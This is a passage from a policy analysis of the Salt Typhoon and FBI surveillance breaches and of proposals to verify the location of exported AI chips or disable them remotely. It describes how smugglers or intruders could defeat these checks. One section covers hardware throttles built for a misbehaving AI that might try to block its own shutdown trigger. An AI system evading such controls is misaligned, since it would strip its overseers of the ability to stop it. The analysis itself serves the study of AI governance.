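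Landau's "almost certainly" is therefore too strong for the breach as a whole. Poor security is enough to explain how the hackers got in, and CALEA may help explain why they found a central record of wiretap targets. To show that the law made matters worse, we would need to know which system the court-order data came from and whether a carrier without CALEA would have stored it more safely, and the public evidence doesn't establish either.

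### Encrypted messages and two opposite rulings

The hackers were still inside several carriers in December 2024, so the FBI urged Americans to switch to encrypted messaging apps. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end hold the keys, so someone who controls the carrier's routers sees scrambled data. The advice was sensible but awkward for the FBI, because the same apps let suspects bypass wiretaps.

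The bureau was still promoting what it called "responsibly managed encryption", in which companies would encrypt messages but remain able to answer court orders, according to an article in The Intercept that Slashdot excerpted. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called this the same argument that the police had been making for over 30 years. The FBI can want people to be safe from China and also want to read messages with a warrant without strictly contradicting itself. But an app that kept a way in for court orders would have to protect it from the same hackers who had just broken into the phone companies' systems.

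On 3 December, CISA (2024) and its American and foreign partners issued voluntary guidance for carriers on monitoring and securing their equipment. The FCC then tried to make basic security compulsory. On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration, it released a ruling on section 105 of CALEA, which requires a court order and an employee's action for any interception within a carrier's switching premises. The House Judiciary Committee had described this requirement in 1994 as a limit on the police. The FCC had since read it as also obliging carriers to avoid equipment from untrusted suppliers that might secretly activate interceptions. In the 2025 ruling, it reasoned that carriers must also keep out foreign hackers, because they must ensure that *only* authorised interceptions occur.

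According to the FCC's later order, a carrier would probably have been breaking the law under the ruling if it failed to change default passwords, require more than a password for log-ins, restrict staff to the systems they needed or fix known flaws. These measures correspond closely to the weaknesses in the agencies' advisory. The duty covered the company's whole network, because a hacker who gets into an ordinary office computer may be able to reach the wiretap system from there. The ruling took effect at once, and the FCC also proposed new rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write and follow security plans.

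Three trade associations, representing mobile, cable and broadband companies, asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw it and drop the proposed rules. The majority said that Section 105 was about wiretaps in one part of the network, and that the earlier commission had stretched it into a duty to secure everything. They said an interception meant capturing a communication as it travelled, so it did not include stealing stored data. They also said the FCC could not enforce its reading of CALEA without first adopting rules, which requires public comment.

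The legal argument has some force, since section 105 refers to the carrier's "switching premises" and its drafters were thinking mainly about the police. But if stealing stored data is not an interception, then, oddly, a spy who copied a carrier's list of wiretap targets would not have intercepted anything under section 105. Another section of CALEA requires carriers to protect information about the government's taps, but that section contains nothing about passwords or software updates.

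The majority also argued that cooperation worked better than a general mandate. Carriers had told the FCC that they were fixing flaws faster, reviewing who could log in and sharing more information about threats. The FCC (2025) said in its announcement that they had shown their security was stronger. These steps are useful, but they are promises by the companies whose security had failed. Gomez objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses. Her argument seems stronger, since the carriers could presumably have changed a default password at any time before 2024.

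In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the FCC's reversal was legally a "rule". An agency must send a rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it. The FCC had not sent this one, arguing that it was only correcting an earlier ruling. GAO's opinion casts doubt on whether the reversal properly took effect, but it did not itself restore the January ruling.

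In late 2026, the FCC's position was that CALEA does not require carriers to secure their whole networks, and the improvements since Salt Typhoon depended largely on voluntary commitments. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had introduced a bill in December 2024 to require more, but it did not advance. In November 2026, he said that Congress could have passed mandatory standards in time to prevent the intrusions if CISA had published its 2022 report when it was written. His claim is optimistic, since Congress did little even after the intrusions became public.

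### The breach of the FBI's own network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on one of its own networks. Malwarebytes' *Hackers may have breached FBI wiretap network via supply chain* (2026) identifies it as the Digital Collection System Network, which stores what the bureau receives from wiretaps and other surveillance. In every earlier case, outsiders had reached surveillance systems or their data at a company, but this time they reached the agency the data was meant for.

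The Justice Department and the FBI told Congress in early March that the hackers had used "a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor's infrastructure" to get past the bureau's security controls, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The phrase could mean an internet provider that sells services to the FBI or a company that supplies the provider. Either way, the bureau depended on the security of a company it did not run. The agencies called the techniques sophisticated, but an unnamed official told *Politico* that an adversary of this calibre will exploit "any unpatched vulnerability or any architectural weakness".

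The network held the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, as well as personal information about people under investigation, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). A pen register records the numbers a phone calls, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. These records don't include conversations, but they would show a foreign service whom the FBI was watching and whom those people talked to. Malwarebytes reports that the system also contains data on ordinary wiretaps and foreign-intelligence warrants.

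These descriptions cover what the network held, and the government has not said what the hackers took. Fox News reported that the breach was confined to FBI systems in the Virgin Islands. The hackers may have seen only a small part of the bureau's surveillance, or they may have found a poorly guarded office with access to much more.

On 23 March senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident" under a 2014 law on the security of government computers. The term covers breaches that are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other American interests, or that expose a significant amount of personal information. Officials could therefore use it without proof of a particular theft. The department set up a working group on cyber resilience, and the FBI said only that it had "identified and addressed" the suspicious activity.

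*The Wall Street Journal* reported that investigators suspected hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, and unnamed officials told *Politico* much the same. The notice to Congress that *Insurance Journal* describes did not name a culprit. China, Russia or a well-funded criminal group would all have an obvious motive, and the public reports don't establish that Salt Typhoon was responsible.

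If the hackers did copy surveillance data, they hijacked the output of wiretaps, but there is no sign that they could start or redirect a tap. CALEA is harder to blame for the FBI breach than for the breaches at the carriers, because the police have to keep the results of their surveillance somewhere, whatever the law requires of phone companies. Even full compliance with the FCC's January 2025 ruling would not have secured the FBI's own computers.

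## Checking where exported AI chips are, 2024–2026

With a wiretap, the police learn whom a suspect is calling. With the access that lawmakers have proposed for AI chips, export officials would learn where a chip is. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces these controls, has no reliable way of knowing where a chip ends up after its first sale abroad, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

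### How restricted chips reach China

The companies that design AI chips often don't sell them directly to users. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, so American police have few opportunities to intervene. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* attributes this explanation to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

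AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips were still getting into China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

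Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers got over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling stays hidden. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models to guess the rest. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 per cent does.

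BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures by companies and visits to foreign buyers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments. But they did this only for shipments they already considered risky, and a smuggler can throw away a tracker with the packaging, which would be harder to do with a check that uses the chip itself.

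### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification sets a limit on a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signed reply. It works as follows:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to check the signature.
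4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

The number has to be new each time because otherwise a smuggler could record the chip's replies and play them back from an ordinary computer left near the server.

If the round trip takes time T and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be no further away than vT/2. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km by fibre. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a radio link can come close to it. The limit is then 1,500 km. The real distance is smaller, since the calculation treats the time the chip spends signing as travel time.

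Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is further. Even in a vacuum, a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to reach Hainan and return, so the chip can't be there or on the mainland. It might be in Thailand instead of Johor, but that doesn't matter for catching smuggling to China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports such checks, treats ruling out China as much easier than finding a chip's exact position.

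A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. If he takes the chip to Shenzhen and sets up a relay in Singapore, the challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence that it is far away. A reply might take 40 milliseconds because the chip is in Shenzhen, or because it is in Johor and the network is congested or the route is roundabout. A slow reply would give BIS a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove smuggling.

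Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The Singapore server alone would be little use for a chip in Hanoi, which is close to the Chinese border. BIS would need a landmark near Hanoi and a very quick reply. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

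Assuming that the signal met ordinary internet delays gives a more precise estimate of a chip's location, but smugglers can exploit that assumption. If replies in a region normally take 10 milliseconds from 500 km away, an inspector who relies on that average will place any chip that replies in 10 milliseconds about 500 km from the server. But a smuggler with a direct line of dark fibre, which is spare optical cable without other people's traffic, might get the same time from nearly 1,000 km. IAPS warns about dark fibre for this reason, though it doesn't defeat the strict limit, since nothing in the cable travels faster than light.

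GPS is far more precise than the timing method, to within about three metres in good conditions. But its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and IAPS says someone can fake them for about $200. The timing method is harder to fake because the inspector measures the delay instead of trusting a position the chip reports.

All of this depends on the chip's private key staying secret. If a smuggler extracts it, he can put the key in a cheap computer in Singapore and run the chip in Shenzhen. The computer will sign each challenge correctly and on time, so the server will be unable to detect the substitution. Extracting keys one at a time may cost too much for a small shipment, but a flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of a given model would be a very effective way to bypass the check.

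### The CSET study

Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ping-based verification with the alternatives in a CSET study that he discussed with Tavenner in October 2026. They considered five kinds of method:

- physical inspections;
- inspections by mail;
- inspections by video;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and ping-based verification.

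The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough. The researchers recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets these criteria.

The two that passed have nearly opposite weaknesses. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips without trusting their keys, but visits take staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. A server can check thousands of chips every day, but it has to trust their keys because it can't see the chips.

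The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is good evidence for trying pings first, because the result held across many sets of assumptions.

But the number of scenarios makes the result sound more certain than it is, because each one is still calculated from assumptions. Nobody has good data on how many chips smugglers divert or how many smugglers could defeat a ping. The model also counts detected chips, whereas the government wants fewer chips to reach China. Feldgoise said the extra cost to smugglers might deter some of them, but that the size of this effect was unknowable. Finally, showing that pings are cheaper than inspections doesn't show that either is worth its cost.

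IAPS estimates that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That seems low for servers that Chinese intelligence would have good reason to attack. But even $20 million would be small compared with the $300 million in chips that went through one Indian company.

Feldgoise acknowledged that pings have serious limitations and thought inspections should supplement them, especially when BIS follows up a suspicious result. This combination seems sensible. BIS would use pings to choose which of thousands of sites to visit, and an inspector could then find out whether a reply was slow because of a bad cable or because the chips had been moved.

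### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) notes that the deadlines had lengthened since May 2025 and suspects industry pressure was the reason. On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered another version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

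News reports often describe the act as a tracking mandate, but Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary several options. The permitted mechanisms include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another entity the Secretary considers reliable;
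- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might be allowed to vouch for its own chips in Europe, while a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia might have to use pings. This makes sense because the risk of smuggling varies a good deal, but it also means the act could pass and lead to little electronic tracking.

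Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that a data centre with advance notice can hide what it doesn't want the auditors to see. A company that had sold some of its chips to China might also borrow others for the day of the visit, which is at least as worrying. An auditor who checks serial numbers could catch the borrowed chips, but only surprise visits would stop a data centre from hiding things beforehand.

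The timetable starts when the act becomes law. The Secretary would have 210 days to send Congress a report on the possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules, and a year to issue final rules and bring the requirement into force. If the act passed at the end of 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. An assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due two years after enactment, and the Secretary would then have up to two more years to require any improvements.

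In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar lists options for a first round of verification that she thinks policymakers could probably introduce in about a year. The verification requirement would apply to chips when companies export them or transfer them abroad, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands already in China.

The amendment is weaker than Cotton's original on reporting. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place or when there is evidence of tampering. Before reporting, companies would get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That delay is useful because many failures will have innocent causes, but a smuggler could use it to move the chips again.

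Under another clause, nothing in the act would direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The act also wouldn't direct the Secretary to require changes to hardware. These clauses limit what the act orders, but they don't ban kill switches, and the amendment leaves the Secretary's other powers under export law untouched.

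The defence bill was the Chip Security Act's best chance of passing in 2026, because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) summarises the provisions on Asia in both. In November the act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version.

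Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members still wanted the measures included in the final package. Scott's support matters because his committee handles export controls in the Senate, but the act had not become law, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

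### The industry's objections and Nvidia's own software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). They are new as an export requirement, but whether they are feasible depends on what the Secretary requires. A chip can easily produce a timed reply, but keeping its key secret from an owner who can open the chip in a laboratory is much harder.

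Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking would not work at scale, because chips sit inside servers that may belong to several layers of companies. This objection only partly applies to the bill, which requires neither real-time tracking nor an exact position. The article's stronger point is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification can therefore catch someone who smuggles a chip, but not a Chinese customer who rents one over the internet.

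Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches, but it offers its own location software for its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

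On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programme. It will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent AI chips to others) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the company aims to help with "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Customers will be able to use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Scott's committee, so it may have hoped to show senators that a mandate was unnecessary.

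The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count. Smugglers may have moved about four times that many to China in two years. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News also reports that the tool relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself, and that Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin models, so older chips can't provide the same proof.

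A dishonest neocloud could install the software on the chips it keeps and sell the rest. But if it had bought 1,000 chips and only 800 reported in, BIS would at least know to ask about the other 200. The tool is therefore most useful if someone compares its results with sales records.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, describes Nvidia's position differently than the industry association does. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in a story published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the act's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him saying their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

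Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account of an unrecorded conversation is not strong evidence on its own. But it is plausible, since Nvidia had already built software that can indicate a chip's country. It also doesn't flatly contradict the association, which said only "potentially infeasible" and speaks for other companies too. Nvidia's engineers may well have meant only that they could make a chip answer a ping, not that they could stop a Chinese laboratory from faking the answers.

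### What an intruder could learn or falsify

Huizenga's amendment would let the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Anyone who broke into that record would find buyers' names and addresses in one place, which is much more than the pings alone could reveal. A 10-millisecond reply places a chip within a circle up to 3,000 km across, and the server could discard even that estimate after noting whether the chip had passed.

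Large data centres are hard to hide, so a foreign intelligence service probably knows where many of them are. It would learn more from the number of chips at each site and who uses them, particularly if some users were allied governments or their contractors. A saboteur could use the same information to choose targets. If the record showed which chips had failed their checks, smugglers could see which shipments BIS suspected and abandon those routes, much as a spy service could with a list of wiretap targets.

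The amendment takes some of this danger into account. It would require the Secretary to seek public comment on how companies should share information securely, and to consider whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. But it doesn't specify how to protect the record. Congress could reduce the risk by having BIS store less. For example, BIS could keep only the country for most chips and leave the street addresses with the companies until it needed to inspect a site.

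An intruder could also make an honest company look like a smuggler, possibly without touching BIS's systems. The Salt Typhoon hackers controlled routers at American carriers. Someone who controlled a router between Johor and Singapore in the same way could delay each reply by 30 milliseconds, so that the chips in Johor no longer appeared to be nearby. If the final rule required companies to report failures, the owner might have to report its own chips to BIS. An inspection would clear this up, but a rival government could waste a lot of inspectors' time by delaying replies from dozens of sites at once.

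Making a smuggled chip appear to be in its approved location would take more access. A smuggler can't shorten the delay below the time a signal needs to travel the distance, but an intruder who controlled the server could record 10 milliseconds when the reply had taken 60. He couldn't forge the chip's signature, because the server would hold only public keys, so the smuggler would have to keep the chip connected and responding. Alternatively, the intruder could skip the test and alter the database directly. In either case he would be hijacking the tracking system to help someone else bypass it. Using several servers under separate management would make it much harder to falsify the delay, but it wouldn't protect a central database.

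A theft from the manufacturer could be worse, because if an AI chip maker kept copies of its chips' keys, as the Clipper scheme did, one break-in could let smugglers answer location checks for any of those chips. The maker can avoid this danger by having each chip generate its own private key and never release it. The maker would still have to guard its firmware signing key, because malicious firmware might answer on another chip's behalf or reveal the chip's own key.

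None of these attacks would stop a chip from working if the system only reports locations. But IAPS describes a possible addition called "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some of its abilities if the regulator can't verify where it is. With region locking, the intruder who delayed the replies from Johor by 30 milliseconds could send an inspector to the wrong place and might also shut down the data centre.

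## Proposals to disable AI chips remotely, 2024–2026

Region locking is one of several designs that people call a kill switch. They differ mainly in what happens when no message reaches the chip. A fail-open chip keeps working until someone orders it to stop, while a fail-closed chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run.

| Design | Message | Who signs it | What the chip checks | If no message arrives |
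|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | An order to halt or slow down | A regulator or the chip's maker | The signature | It keeps working (fail-open) |
| Location lock | A landmark server's reply to the chip's random number | The landmark's operator | The signature and the delay | It stops or loses some functions (fail-closed) |
| Expiring licence | Permission for a fixed amount of work | A regulator, the maker or several governments | The signature, and that the licence is new and meant for this chip | It stops or slows down when the allowance runs out (fail-closed) |
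| Connection limit | A list of chips it may exchange data with at full speed | Probably the exporter or the maker | Whether the other chip is on the list | It keeps computing but has only slow links to unlisted chips |

A stop command is the simplest design and the easiest to evade. A smuggler controls the cables into his own data centre, so he can block the command or take the chips offline. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects stop commands for this reason.

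Remote shutdown mechanisms could still help an owner who wants them to work, such as a cloud company that suspects its AI system of misbehaving. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a gentler version for this purpose. It assumes that the AI might control all the software on the machine, so it puts the limits in circuits that software can't reach. A signed trigger would slow the chip down instead of stopping it, because a full shutdown would also halt any harmless work on the same chip.

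Ma and Forzani tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. Cutting its L2 cache, a store of fast memory, to one eighth of its size made the chip up to 80 per cent slower at reading a prompt but hardly affected how fast it wrote an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading. A chip would therefore need both limits to slow down the whole job. The circuits would be cheap and would take effect in well under a millisecond, but Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI or a person might try to block the trigger.

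A location lock reverses the ping described earlier. The chip times the reply from a landmark server and uses the delay to decide whether it is in a permitted area. Whoever runs the landmark can switch off a particular chip by refusing to answer it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest hiding the chip's identity from the landmark to make this harder. A location lock also needs a working network connection, because the chip has to measure the delay and the reply therefore can't be delivered offline.

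Connection limits are meant to prevent chips from being used to train leading AI models, which requires thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. Many smaller jobs do not. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal to keep communication outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. Such limits are becoming less useful as researchers find ways to train models over slow links. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but a limit built into a chip has to work for years, during which these training methods may improve.

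### How an expiring licence works

Two think-tank reports gave the expiring licence its present form in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, proposed a security module that would block a chip without an up-to-date "operating licence". The RAND Corporation called its version "offline licensing". According to Ansari, chips under RAND's scheme would drop to 1 per cent of their normal performance when the licence expired. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which keeps some features of a processor locked until the customer has a licence for them.

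Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, set out the simplest version he could think of, which a manufacturer might add to existing chips with a firmware update. It works as follows:

1. The regulator writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. It signs the file with its private key.
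2. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
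4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it doesn't find one, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days.

Licensing works without a live connection, because the signature proves that a licence is genuine however it reached the chip. The owner of a data centre with no internet link could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator from another computer, receive the licences, and carry them in on a disk. The regulator can shut down a chip by ceasing to issue licences for it, without having to find the chip or send it anything. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

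If a licence lasts six days, a chip may run for six days after the regulator decides to stop it, and longer if the owner has saved spare licences. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but give an honest owner less time to fix a problem with renewals. Existing chips may also lack room to record many short licences, since Petrie thought they might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of permanent memory.

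Other designs measure work differently. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would count the arithmetic operations a chip performs, so that a large training run would need fresh approval before it could finish. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers counting memory transfers. Clock cycles are a cruder measure of work, but Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and he only wanted to turn chips on or off.

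### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware version is weak because an attacker with the chip in a laboratory may need to defeat only one lock. Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own meter and control over an essential circuit. One block might control a switch that sends data left or right. If that block stopped working, data would go to the wrong place and the chip's results would be useless.

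Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie aimed to stop even an attacker with a secret budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats resisting a government as a more ambitious goal.

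Each block would instead generate a random 128-bit number and send it out, and the regulator would sign a licence valid only for that number. The exchange could still happen by disk, though some owners of isolated data centres might object to exporting about 10 kilobytes of data they can't easily interpret.

The main design stores no secret on the chip. Its blocks contain only the regulator's public key, so a smuggler who takes one apart learns nothing that helps him forge a licence. This is an advantage over ping-based location verification, which fails if someone extracts the chip's private key.

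Someone who stole the regulator's private key could write unlimited licences and unlock every smuggled chip that relied on it. Recovery would be hard because Petrie would build the public key permanently into the circuit. But the theft would not by itself let anyone switch off other people's chips, since extra licences only give a chip more permission to run.

The 2024 design has an exception because its chips accept only licence numbers higher than the last one they used. A thief who could also deliver files to someone else's chip might forge a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance. The chip would use up the allowance, halt, and then reject every genuine licence as too old. The random numbers in Petrie's main 2025 design would prevent this.

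A saboteur could do more damage by stopping the regulator from issuing licences. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop permanently. Cutting the connection between owners and the regulator would also stop them once their current licences ran out. He recommends using licences that last for days and having a backup way to deliver them, such as satellite links or couriers.

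Petrie and colleagues propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", in which the chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that inspects everything going in and out. The second processor could enforce more specific rules than an on-off switch, such as requiring a licence only for very large training runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also lists encrypted links between approved groups of chips, which could enforce a connection limit. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secrets inside and might destroy the chip. The erasing mechanism would be separate from the second processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

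Under a less drastic proposal, a chip whose licence expired could fall back to a "baseline ruleset" that always allowed some work, such as small jobs or approved AI models. A hospital using an approved model could then keep running it during a dispute between governments. But nobody could reliably force owners to update these permanent rules, so a smuggler who found a loophole might be able to use it indefinitely.

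### What supporters want it for

One of supporters' two main purposes is export enforcement. A stolen chip would stop working within days, and a smuggled one would stop once the regulator refused to renew its licence. If locks made smuggled chips worthless, the government might let companies sell to countries it now considers too risky. CNAS recommends offering chipmakers access to such markets as a reward for building the locks.

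An expiring licence lets a regulator act on evidence of smuggling but does little to provide that evidence. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Under a licensing scheme, the shell company could have kept applying for renewals and forwarding the licence files to China. The regulator would have had to discover that the chips were gone, through a surprise inspection or a location check, before it could refuse to renew.

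The other purpose is to halt dangerous AI development. In Petrie's example, a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Governments could then withhold licences while they decided what to do. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this a "pause button". Petrie and colleagues think it could also help rival states trust each other, because chips might require signatures from a majority of governments before a large training run could start.

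Locking only newly exported chips could still reduce smuggling, but enforcing a pause would require locks on almost everyone's chips, including those of American companies, since a developer who wanted to continue could use chips without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips would keep running outside any such system for a substantial period, even if it covered every new chip.

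Both purposes also raise the question of who should hold the signing key. CNAS mentions the manufacturer or a regulator. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes signed licences for deployed AI agents, treats whoever holds the key as the real governing authority. This seems right, because even if a treaty gave 20 governments a vote on pausing AI, the vote would be only advisory if one of them could sign licences alone.

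### How far the designs are from real chips

Petrie found from Nvidia's documents that the H100 already has two of the features his 2024 design needs: it can check that its firmware is genuine and refuse to go back to an older version. He guessed that a willing manufacturer could build a trial version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and start shipping it to customers within a year.

Licences that could withstand a skilled attacker are much further off. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began in 2027 might therefore not cover most chips until the early or middle 2030s.

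In April 2026, Ansari compared the readiness of 20 mechanisms. He rated software-based location checks as needing only engineering work. He rated hardware off-switches and remote disablement as still needing research, a category he used for plausible ideas without working prototypes. He called connection limits built into the chip speculative, and found no published analysis of what limit would block the largest AI training runs while permitting legitimate supercomputing. That July, Ma and Forzani's study added detailed circuit designs and measurements, but the measurements came from a simulator.

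### The quarrel over the H20

In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, told Reuters that he wanted one rule to make companies track exported chips and another to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The second rule would stop a chip even in a permitted country if its owner had no right to buy it, though people sometimes describe it as only stopping chips in the wrong place.

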